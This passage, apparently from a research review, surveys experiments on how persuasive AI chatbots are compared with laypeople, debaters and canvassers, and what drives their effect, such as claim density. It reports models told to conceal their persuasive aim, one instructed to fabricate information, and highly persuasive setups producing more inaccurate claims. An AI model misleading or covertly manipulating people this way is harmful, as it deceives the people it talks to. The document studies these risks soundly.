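One such feature is length. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of the three stages, so it had at most six sentences in total. With so little room, the choice of which point to make first matters more, and knowing the opponent could help with that choice. The researchers suspect that the data about the opponent affected which issues GPT-4 raised, because its style was much the same with and without the data. In the British study, the conversations were longer, so a model could try different arguments and use the replies to identify what worried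 a participant.

The donation appeals count against this explanation. They were even shorter, with a limit of 280 characters, yet GPT-4.5's personalized versions were rated no higher than its generic ones. Asking for donations is a different task from debating, though. Varying both the length of the replies and the access to personal data would test the explanation directly, but none of these experiments did so.

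Some experiments may also have supplied the wrong kind of data. In a letter responding to Hackenburg and Margetts, the psychologists Teeny and Matz argued that simple demographic facts are too crude and that personality traits or moral values would work better. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) offers some support, finding that political advertisements reworded to match readers' personalities were slightly more persuasive than generic ones.

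In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their result did not rule out benefits from richer data or better methods. But they argued that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that real campaigns have this information and seldom have psychological profiles. They added that their experiment, unlike several that Teeny and Matz relied on, measured attitude change directly in a large randomised sample.

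The type of data cannot explain the pattern of results. Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 six demographic facts, the crude kind of data that Teeny and Matz thought would fail, and obtained the largest estimate. Hackenburg and Margetts used up to nine similar facts and found no benefit. The models in the British study had fuller information, including people's stated reasons, and gained less than 1 percentage point.

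The benefit of personalization also depends on how persuasive the generic message is. Hackenburg and Margetts instructed the version of GPT-4 without personal data to choose its arguments, tone and style for maximum persuasiveness, and its message on China moved opinion by almost 12 percentage points. If one argument is the strongest for nearly everyone, a model that tailors its message may replace that argument with a weaker one. That would explain why tailoring reduced the effect on China and NATO. In the GPT-4 debates, by contrast, the version without personal data was not clearly more persuasive than ordinary people who had a few minutes to write, which left more room for personalization to help.

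The British experiments show little sign that weaker models gain more from personal data. The gain from personalization was similar in the first and third experiments, although the first included models far smaller and less persuasive than those in the third. If personalization added little mainly because strong models already persuade well without it, weaker models should have gained more.

The GPT-4 debates also had no group in which GPT-4 received false data about its opponent. GPT-4 got the opponent's survey answers with an instruction to use them persuasively, and that instruction may have changed its arguments even if the answers were no help, as may have happened with the digital privacy messages. A larger experiment might confirm the 49 per cent advantage, but it would need a group with false data to show that the advantage comes from knowing the opponent.

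## AI against crowd workers, champion debaters and canvassers

In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 argued with ordinary Americans who had a few minutes to write. Up to early 2025, experiments of this kind found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. In 2026, researchers tested newer models against champion debaters and professional canvassers, and the models were more persuasive than every group.

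### Rough parity until 2025

In *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (2023), Huang and Wang combined 121 randomised experiments on communicators such as virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors. Overall, AI was as persuasive as humans. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel compared large language models alone with humans. They searched for studies up to May 2025, screened 112 and kept only experiments that directly compared models with human persuaders. This left seven studies with 17,422 participants and 12 separate results, two of them from the GPT-4 debates.

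The studies used different scales, so Hölbling and colleagues converted each result to a common measure called Hedges' g:

*g ≈ (average outcome with AI − average outcome with a human) ÷ standard deviation of the outcomes*

The formula for g also includes a small correction for sample size. Researchers usually call a g of 0.2 a small effect. The combined estimate was 0.02 in AI's favour, with a confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093, so any average difference was probably tiny.

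The results behind that average differed widely, and about 76 per cent of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the choice of model, the subject, and whether people read a single message or had a conversation explained these differences. None of the three was significant when analysed separately, but a combined analysis accounted for 82 per cent of the real variation. AI did worse relative to humans in single messages than in conversations, by 0.49 on the same scale, and worse on politics than on health, by 0.22.

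The combined analysis is fragile because it estimates six quantities from 12 results and, as Hölbling and colleagues warn, may fit noise in the data. All five results for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came from single messages, and all three for Anthropic's Claude models came from conversations. Only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, so the estimated benefit of conversation depends on comparing political debates in one study with health stories in another. Its estimates also put GPT-3 above GPT-4 in persuasiveness, which is hard to believe.

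Conversation is still a plausible cause of the variation. In the British study published in *Science*, the same model shifted opinion more in a conversation than in a message. But humans may also persuade better when they can reply to objections, so the finding does not show that conversation favours AI over humans.

The 12 results also mix several outcomes, including changes of opinion, stated intentions and ratings of how persuasive a message seemed. The analysis did not account for how skilled or motivated the human persuaders were.

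### Four groups of human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) varied the skill and motivation of the human persuaders in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (also titled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. Three measured opinions on ten UK policy positions, and the fourth measured donations to charity.

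The opinion experiments used typed conversations, with the same kind of ratings and non-political control chats as the British study in *Science*. This time, software randomly assigned each person to a human persuader, an AI persuader or the control group. Nobody told the persuadees whether their partner was human. The median persuasive conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They were told to persuade by providing information.

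The table shows how the researchers chose, prepared and paid each human group. The last two columns give each group's persuasive effect and AI's lead over that group, both in percentage points.

| Group | Selection | Preparation | Pay | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | UK-representative sample from Prolific | None | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top 10% | 4.7 | 8.2 |
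| 87 tournament winners | Top tenth or so of 1,154 contestants | 4 days' notice; about 13 tournament conversations | £24 an hour; about £8 per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at a major international competition | 21 days' notice; about 8 hours' paid research; about 5 practice conversations | £30 an hour; about £8.50 per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
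| 19 professional canvassers | Staff of a UK fundraising firm | 7 days' notice | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All four leads are statistically significant. They compare each group with AI's average effect across the three opinion experiments, which was roughly 13 points.

The tournament had four elimination rounds over three weeks, in which the contestants held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of people. The winners, like the debaters, then earned a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the more persuasive they were relative to AI. The debaters included four world champions and 11 continental champions, and had competed for almost nine years on average. They chose by vote the ten positions they expected to argue most persuasively. Every other persuader, including the AI models, had to argue for those same positions, so AI's lead can't have come from having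 easier positions to argue.

Selecting laypeople by their results made a clear difference. The tournament winners moved opinion by 2.5 points more than random laypeople from the same website. The debaters, who had years of training and did paid research, moved it only about one point more than the winners. The canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, did about as well as the winners.

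Canvassers may have lost some of their usual advantage because the conversations took place only in text, where they couldn't use their voice or a friendly manner to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that humans might do better, or worse, in speech or face to face. They also cite research finding that political messages were only slightly more persuasive in video than in text, and that attentive listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. AI persuaders can now talk too. *The Sound of Persuasion* describes an experiment in which 4,300 people had phone conversations with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their political views. The experiment was designed to compare male- and female-sounding voices, so it doesn't show how AI agents compare with human callers.

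The debaters faced a different handicap, because in a debating competition a speaker has to answer a prepared opponent in front of judges. Here, each persuader had a listener to themselves, and only that listener argued the other side. In this respect the experiment resembles consultancy more than debate. AI "beat" the debaters in that the people it talked to moved further than the people the debaters talked to. The experiment cannot show who would have won if a debater and an AI had addressed the same listener and could attack each other's weakest claims.

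### Individuals and converts

A group average could hide a few humans who were as persuasive as AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each of the 275 people who took part in the first two opinion experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for one of the elite debaters after coaching, compared with 13.9 for AI in those experiments.

These estimates are rough, since a typical layperson had only about eight conversations and a typical debater about 18. The method also pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average, which makes an exceptional persuader harder to spot. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates (debaters who returned for coaching have two each) were significantly higher than AI's. If every human had been exactly as persuasive as AI, chance would have produced about 16 such estimates. The experiments gave no sign that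 anyone can match these models at this task, though such a person may exist.

AI also led on all ten policy positions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially agreed less. It was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for those at the 75th, who had less room to increase their agreement.

The persuaders rank the same by conversion rate as by average shift. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent ended up on the persuader's side after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

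Dropout may have biased the results, because in the first two experiments people were more likely to leave before the final questions if they had a human partner. Overall, about 4 to 5 per cent of people left early. AI still led when the researchers recalculated its lead under unfavourable assumptions about who had left.

### Coaching the debaters

In games such as Go, human players have improved by studying the programs that beat them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether debaters could do the same. They invited the elite debaters back, and 43 returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool.

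The debaters could chat with the AI and read the instructions it had received. They could also reread their own earlier conversations and see how far each one had shifted the persuadee's opinion. They had received no feedback on their persuasiveness before this. At any point in a conversation, they could use the tool to see what the AI would have said in their place. They then argued for the same positions again in new conversations, with similar bonuses.

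Coaching lengthened their messages by about ten words, or 19 per cent, and led them to make 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the improvement could be due to chance.

AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after. The 6.0-point lead is larger than the one in the table because it uses only AI's results from the same experiment. The debaters' gain accounts for about half of the drop. The rest seems to have come from AI performing slightly worse in the second experiment.

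Although eight hours of practice is short compared with the years that professional players spend studying games, the debaters already had the relevant skills and could see exactly what the AI did. The typing conditions may have prevented them from copying it. The website blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, so debaters with hours of research to draw on had to retype any prepared argument. Human persuaders also couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. Before coaching, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while AI's averaged 294 words and arrived within a second. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

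Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that humans would be faster in settings where they can paste prepared answers. Campaign workers who text voters from a script, for example, could do this. None of the human groups had a library of prepared answers, so it is unknown how much of the gap a good one would close.

### Asking for money

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After the conversation, each persuadee could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

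| Persuader | Effect on the share of the bonus donated | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | +21.3 pp | +16.6 to +26.0 |
| Professional canvassers | +6.6 pp | +1.5 to +11.6 |
| **AI's lead** | **+14.7 pp** | **+11.3 to +18.1** |

Each percentage point of the bonus was worth one penny, so AI raised nearly 15 pence more per person than the canvassers did. The share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher with AI, and donors gave an average of 12.9 percentage points more of their bonus.

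The persuadees also rated AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, and rated its arguments as stronger. They rated it higher on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, from arousing emotion to helping people plan their donation. The researchers suspect that these ratings partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. Because the AI scored higher on every question, the ratings are weak evidence of what it did differently.

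Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, objects that the experiment overstates its result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to ordinary donations. The objection is fair, since people had received the money as a windfall minutes earlier and giving it away cost them almost nothing. The experiment is good evidence that AI can influence a real choice and not only a rating, but it doesn't show that AI would sign up more regular donors than a canvasser. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues themselves list large and recurring donations among the things still to test.

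The experiment also left out part of a canvasser's job, getting people to listen at all. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. The participants were in a paid study, so both AI and the canvassers had their attention from the start.

None of the persuaders knew the person they were talking to. Much real persuasion happens between friends, or between doctors and patients, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that messages from someone familiar can be unusually effective. AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the listener already trusts.

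Linch accepts that AI outperformed the experts in these experiments, but rates AI's persuasive ability between that of a median human and a median professional. These views are largely compatible because Linch's definition of persuasion also includes building relationships, attracting attention and influencing the wider public. For the narrower task of changing a stranger's mind in one typed conversation, the experiments are much stronger evidence than a general impression of AI's influence.

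### Which models persuade most

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares seven models with one another and with a human advocate on video, in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The topics were raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents.

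Their main measure was the share of people who took the persuader's side after the conversation, relative to a control group. These shares are not comparable with the average shifts in opinion from the expert study.

In the first experiment, in August 2025, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing for the tuition policy. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points. Conversations with the four models tested that month raised it by 20.3 points on average, and every model did better than the video. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used the result of a similar video from an earlier study. After adjusting for differences between the participants, they estimated its effect at 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for AI.

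The comparison helps a campaign choose between an advertisement and a chatbot, but it is a weak test of whether humans or AI argue better. The typical chatbot conversation lasted seven turns and contained about 600 words from the AI, far more than anyone can say in a minute. Viewers also can't raise objections to a video. A human advocate with the same time and the chance to reply might have been just as persuasive.

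Some of the same researchers had earlier compared older Claude models with human campaign material and found no significant difference. That study supplied two of the 12 results in the meta-analysis. The change suggests that newer models are more persuasive, which would help explain why earlier studies found parity and newer ones do not. This evidence is indirect because no experiment here tested older and newer models side by side against the same humans.

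The second experiment, in November 2025, tested four models without a human comparison. Each model argued under either plain instructions, which told it only to persuade, or instructions to rely on information, which used the same wording as the British study in *Science*. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Model | Overall | Plain instructions | Information instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
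| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that Claude models are generally the most persuasive and Grok the least. The overall estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 3 to 5 points, because the effects varied between topics and sides. The estimates for the minimum wage alone are more precise, and Claude clearly leads Grok there, by 16.7 points to 10.7.

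The ranking of the other models depends on their instructions. GPT-5 with plain instructions did as well as Claude at its best, but instructions to persuade through information almost halved its effect. Every model in the expert study's opinion experiments had instructions of this kind. If GPT-5.4 responds to them as GPT-5 did, that study may have underestimated how persuasive it can be.

In the second experiment, the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing opinion. All four models moved people in both directions, but they were better at winning support for the two policies than at turning supporters against them. Claude's effect was 26.2 points when it argued for the policies and 11.8 points when it argued against them. The difference might come from the models, the policies or the participants, since the people who heard each side had started with opposite views. Because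 the models could persuade people both for and against the same policy, their success did not depend on being on the right side.

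## Which features of an argument predict a change of mind

Researchers have tried to explain why chatbots persuade by studying their arguments and what listeners believe about the speaker. The factor with the most evidence is the number of factual claims, although nobody has yet established why more claims persuade more.

### Eight instructions

In each conversation of the British study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model one of eight instructions at random.

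| Instruction | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information | Present a lot of high-quality facts and evidence |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views and listen at length before arguing |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative |
| Norms | Show that other people, especially similar or important ones, agree |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the listener's own moral values |
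| Debate | Combine rhetorical techniques found in debates in the UK Parliament |
| Mega | Choose freely among all of these strategies, or use none |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible, with no strategy given |

The information instruction worked best, with a persuasive effect of 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. The second-best instruction beat the basic one by only 1.37 points, so storytelling added at most that much. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic instruction.

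Some theories of political psychology hold that people resist facts that threaten their group loyalties, and so predict that appeals to identity and values work better than facts. Hackenburg and colleagues count their result as evidence against this view, but add that they tested these strategies only as current AI carries them out. This qualification matters most for storytelling and deep canvassing. A chatbot has no personal experiences to share, and one that starts by listening uses several turns of a seven-turn conversation before it makes an argument.

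In the 2026 expert study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, human persuaders reported that in 71 per cent of their conversations they relied more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. However, the persuaders chose their own approach and may have turned to stories when facts were not working.

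### Counting the claims

An instruction to use facts may also change a model's tone or the order of its points, so Hackenburg and colleagues tested the role of facts more directly by measuring claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. "Rail fares rose last year" would count, unlike "rail fares are unfair." GPT-4o found 466,769 claims in about 91,000 conversations. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their counts had a correlation of 0.87 with GPT-4o's.

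The researchers compared the average number of claims and the average opinion afterwards across the eight instructions, which they had assigned at random. Comparing individual conversations would have been misleading, because a curious listener asks more questions, which draws out more claims, and may also be readier to change their mind. In a line fitted through the averages, each extra claim went with 0.30 more points of persuasion (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation was 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the strength of the relationship is very uncertain.

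A further analysis covered every condition in the study, including the choice of model, its training and its instructions. It compared how well three statistical models predicted people's final opinions. One ignored claim density, one included it, and one used everything the researchers had varied. In effect, the calculation was:

*share explained = (fit with claim density − fit without it) ÷ (best possible fit − fit without it)*

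Claim density explained 44 per cent of the differences in persuasion that the experimental conditions produced, and 75 per cent among models that had their developers' own training, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. These figures don't show how much claim density explains why one person changed their mind and another did not.

The slope fits some of the study's other results better than others. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6. At 0.30 points each, the additional claims would account for about 5.1 of the 6.5 points by which these combinations beat the average. But choosing replies with the reward model made the open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive while adding only 1.15 claims:

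*1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points*

Unless each claim had a much larger effect in these conversations, most of the gain came from a quality of the replies other than the number of claims. The reward model may have given higher scores to replies with better claims, or to replies with some other feature of the writing.

### Evidence against a general rule

Chen and colleagues gave newer models the same information instruction and found no overall benefit. In their second experiment, models given the instruction shifted opinions about the minimum wage by 14.0 points, compared with 13.7 for models given plain instructions. On tuition fees for immigrants, the shifts were 15.8 points with the information instruction and 18.4 with plain instructions. The instruction made both GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, two OpenAI models, less persuasive. In the first experiment, it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

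The researchers had a language model read small batches of conversations and suggest which chatbot strategies might explain why some were more persuasive. They merged the suggestions into ten strategies. A second model then rated, from 1 to 5, how prominent each strategy was in each of 4,790 conversations. The table shows the change in opinion, on a five-point scale, associated with each extra point in a strategy's rating.

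| Strategy | Associated change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition | +0.379 |
| Citing sources, evidence and numbers | +0.007 |
| Acknowledging uncertainty and trade-offs | −0.117 |
| Challenging or rebutting the person | −0.334 |

The figure for sources and numbers could easily be zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why the information instruction did not increase persuasion. They also warn that these are correlations and that causation could run the other way. For example, a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is starting to agree, and to rebut someone who keeps objecting. The prominence of sources also differs from the number of claims, since a message can contain ten checkable claims without citing a source for any.

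The randomised comparison of instructions is therefore the more serious challenge to the British result. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models explain the difference. They also used only two topics, compared with 707 in the British study, so an instruction that suited those topics badly would have strongly affected their averages.

Lin and colleagues also tested the role of facts by forbidding chatbots to use them. The chatbots lost more than half their persuasive power, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Chen and colleagues object that banning facts may make a model worse at conversation in general, in which case the missing facts would account for only part of the loss.

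### Slowing the AI down

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited how much the AI could write and kept the information instruction. They set targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, based on how the elite debaters had written before coaching. Controlling the speed was easy, because the software could hold back each reply for a randomly varied time. Length was harder, because the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

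*new target = (debaters' average − share of data collected × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of data collected)*

Suppose a model had averaged 59 words when the researchers had collected half their data. Its next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 59) ÷ 0.5 = 43 words. Meeting that target would bring its final average down to 51.

The slowed AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per reply over 1,396 conversations. It made about 12 claims per conversation, while the unrestricted AI made about 37. Its persuasive effect was 4.2 points smaller than the unrestricted AI's and about the same as the coached debaters' (a difference of 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations lasted 6.4 turns with the slowed AI and 6.5 with the unrestricted AI, so the limits did not make people leave sooner.

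When the AI was slowed, listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points on 100-point scales. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell less, by 6.8 and 6.4 points. Listeners also rated the slowed AI as 7.5 points more human. The researchers expected this pattern if the AI had been persuading mainly through information.

The experiment is strong evidence that AI's lead over the debaters depended on writing more and writing it faster. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims produced the lead, because the limits changed the number of words, the number of claims and the waiting time together. People who wait a minute and a half for each short reply may lose interest. Testing an AI that waited just as long but then sent 300 words would show how much the delay mattered.

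It is also unclear why the coached debaters and the slowed AI tied. After coaching, the debaters made 54 per cent more claims, but that was only about 1.6 more per conversation, which implies that they ended up making between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and still did no better. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or the debaters had other strengths that made up for making fewer.

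### Claims against words

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also compared claim density with persuasive effect across 13 groups of conversations, including laypeople, debaters before and after coaching, and several AI models. Differences in claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups (R² = 0.89). The fit was about as close among the human groups alone (0.89) and the AI groups alone (0.90), so the relationship does not arise merely because AI makes more claims than humans and is also more persuasive.

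The researchers measured the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 would add as much persuasion as going from 20 to 40, and each additional claim would add less than the one before. An R² this high is easier to reach with 13 averages than with thousands of individuals, whose opinions change for many reasons.

After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. Humans were 0.9 points less persuasive when the analysis excluded the slowed AI and 1.4 points more persuasive when the analysis included it, but either difference could be due to chance.

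Longer messages usually contain more claims, so length alone might have persuaded people. When the researchers put the number of words and the number of claims into the same statistical model, the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion. Among equally long conversations, those with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. This suggests that a persuader gains little from padding, although the researchers did not vary claims and length separately. The result also does not show whether the claims had to be true.

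### Confidence and warmth

A confident tone does not explain why AI was more persuasive than humans, although earlier research had suggested that language models persuade people by sounding certain. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues counted words that express certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", and hedges such as "perhaps". The AI used fewer of both than the human persuaders did, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce its lead. A confident tone might still help a given speaker.

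The effect of warmth is harder to separate from the effect of giving more information. In UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), a researcher describes an experiment in which people found conversations with GPT-4 more pleasant than conversations with human persuaders. GPT-4 agreed with them more often and exchanged more pleasantries. But it also made more arguments, wrote eight sentences for every two from a human, and gave practical help such as naming vegan brands. Any of these differences could have made it more persuasive.

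The expert study has a similar problem, because the slowed AI was both less informative and less enjoyable to talk to. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots that affirmed people's concerns tended to persuade them more, but a chatbot has more to affirm when the listener is already receptive. Warmth may well help, but a convincing test would have to vary tone while keeping the claims the same.

### Why more claims might persuade more

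Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer three explanations for the link between claims and persuasion, and acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish between them.

- **Claims add up.** Each claim moves the listener a little further.
- **One claim hits.** Most claims have no effect on a given listener, but a longer list is more likely to include one that matters to them.
- **Volume is a sign.** The listener does not weigh each claim, but assumes that a side with so much to say must have a strong case.

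Psychologists call the last of these the "length-is-strength" heuristic. *Persuasion Index* (2026), a framework for analysing persuasive text, attributes it to 1984 work by Petty and Cacioppo and associates it with audiences who are not closely involved in an issue.

The weak results for personalization count against the idea that a message persuades when one of its claims happens to suit the reader. If people differed greatly in which claims moved them, a model that knew someone's reasons for their opinion should have been able to choose the right claims and been much more persuasive. In the British study, personalization added less than half a point, though the model may have been bad at choosing claims. The finding that claims matter more than words counts against the simplest volume explanation, that people respond to a message's length, but they could still be responding to the number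 of separate claims.

An experiment to distinguish between the explanations could start with a fixed set of 12 claims about a policy. Participants would first say what concerned them about the policy, and the researchers would then randomly assign them to one of four groups. The table shows how large the effect in each group should be under each explanation.

| What the group reads | Claims add up | One claim hits | Volume is a sign |
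|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 claims | Large | Large | Large |
| 3 claims chosen at random | Small | Small | Small |
| 3 claims matched to the person's concerns | Small | Large | Small |
| 3 random claims and a note that 9 more support the policy | Small | Small | Large |

The third group would need claims that are well matched to people's concerns, so a pilot study should first find out which claims persuade people with which concerns. If more than one explanation is true, the last two groups would both fall between the extremes.

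A judge who hears more claims may be learning more if each claim adds to the case. But if judges only take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, a debater can win by making more of them, regardless of their quality.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also suggest that long, fast messages may leave people less chance to think of objections. How much people argue back may also depend on who they think is speaking.

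### Who the speaker seems to be

In *From People to Prompts* (2026), the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino describes experiments he ran with S. Jung in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the person's initial view, but some people believed their partner was a chatbot and others believed it was another participant. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

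Tomaino attributes this to a belief that AI can't be persuaded. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many said its position was fixed in advance or that it could not hold a real opinion. Someone who sees no chance of changing their partner's mind has less reason to defend their own view.

The effect may not extend to every subject. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes research in which AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognised it as AI. People may defend a conspiracy theory against anyone, but may think a preference for morning exercise is worth defending only when they might persuade the other person.

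Labels on chatbots have also made little difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that was prompted with the information instruction from the British study and argued for a policy. Opinions moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position without a label and 13.1 points when a prominent label identified it as AI. This doesn't contradict Tomaino's result, because participants knew they were talking to an AI even without the label. At least 98 per cent of every group said so afterwards.

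The speaker's supposed nationality made no clear difference either. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate a chatbot for three rounds about government surveillance or social media. The chatbot was always GPT-4o, but they introduced it to some people as the American "DiscoveryAI" and to others as the Chinese "ZhengheAI". It argued against each person's initial view, and average agreement with its side rose from 25.4 to 35.8 out of 100.

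Before the debate, participants trusted the supposedly Chinese model's goodwill and integrity less than the American model's, but they did not trust its competence less. They moved about as far towards its position as towards the American model's. The results rule out only a difference larger than 0.28 standard deviations, which is a fairly small effect. The researchers had expected people to argue back more against the Chinese model. If anything, they argued back slightly less, but the data were too uncertain to show whether there was a difference. The analysis included only people who could recall the chatbot's name and country afterwards, so a failure to notice the label cannot explain the result.

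Disclosing the chatbot's instructions had a much larger effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label together with these instructions, which included the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its aim. Opinions in this group moved 6.3 points, about half as far as in the others. These participants argued back more and found the chatbot colder and more manipulative. Because the disclosure combined several facts, it is unclear whether the aim, the method or the concealment made people more wary.

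A decrease in the number of claims is unlikely to explain the drop. The chatbot had the same instructions in every group and could not tell which disclosure a person had seen, and people who had read its instructions sent it slightly more messages than those who saw no label. Much of the effect of a fact-filled conversation therefore seems to depend on the listener not knowing that the speaker is trying to persuade them. A judge in a debate knows this because both debaters openly argue to win, so the same number of claims might move a judge less than it moved the participants.

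## Whether true claims persuade better than false ones

If only true claims persuaded people, positions with more facts behind them would have an advantage. Whether they actually have one depends on whether persuasive conversations contain more errors, whether those errors help to persuade, and whether listeners notice them.

The truth of a claim also differs from the truth of the conclusion it supports. Anyone can check whether rail fares rose last year, but whether the railways should be publicly owned would still be contested. Experiments on political issues can therefore test only whether true claims persuade better than false ones. To test whether true conclusions persuade better, researchers have used conspiracy theories and quiz questions, where the correct answer is known.

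### Errors in the most persuasive conversations

In the British study, Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100, and they counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. The fact-checkers who had counted claims for the study also rated the claims' accuracy, and their ratings correlated at 0.84 with GPT-4o's. All the messages the fact-checkers checked came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so it is less certain how well the method works for other models.

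Overall, 81 per cent of claims were accurate. But the information instruction, which persuaded people most, made the most persuasive models less accurate. The table shows the percentage of these models' claims that were accurate.

| Model | Information instruction | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

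The two versions of GPT-4o show the same pattern. The March 2025 version shifted opinion by 3.5 percentage points more than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 29.7 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0 per cent. These combinations also produced about four times as many claims as average, so each conversation contained six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

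A model told to keep supplying facts may run out of good ones, which would explain why accuracy fell. But greater persuasiveness did not always come with lower accuracy. Among models that the researchers trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Further training on highly persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and left persuasiveness about the same, whereas selecting replies with the reward model slightly reduced accuracy.

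### Whether the errors persuade

The errors could have caused the extra persuasion or been a by-product of making more claims. To find out, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to use fabricated information. The model was 0.73 points less persuasive with this instruction than with the ordinary information instruction, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is weak evidence that lying doesn't help, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In conversations with ten claims each, that is one extra inaccurate claim every four conversations. An AI that invented most of its evidence might have produced a different result.

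The researchers also compared all the conditions in each experiment, using a formula of this form:

*average attitude change = a + b × inaccurate claims + c × all claims*

An inaccurate claim counts in both terms, so it adds b + c to the predicted change, while an accurate claim adds only c. The estimate of b was not significantly above zero in any of the three experiments, so there was no sign that false claims persuade more than true ones. But if b is zero, a false claim persuades exactly as much as a true one, and a persuader who has run out of true claims can still gain by inventing false ones.

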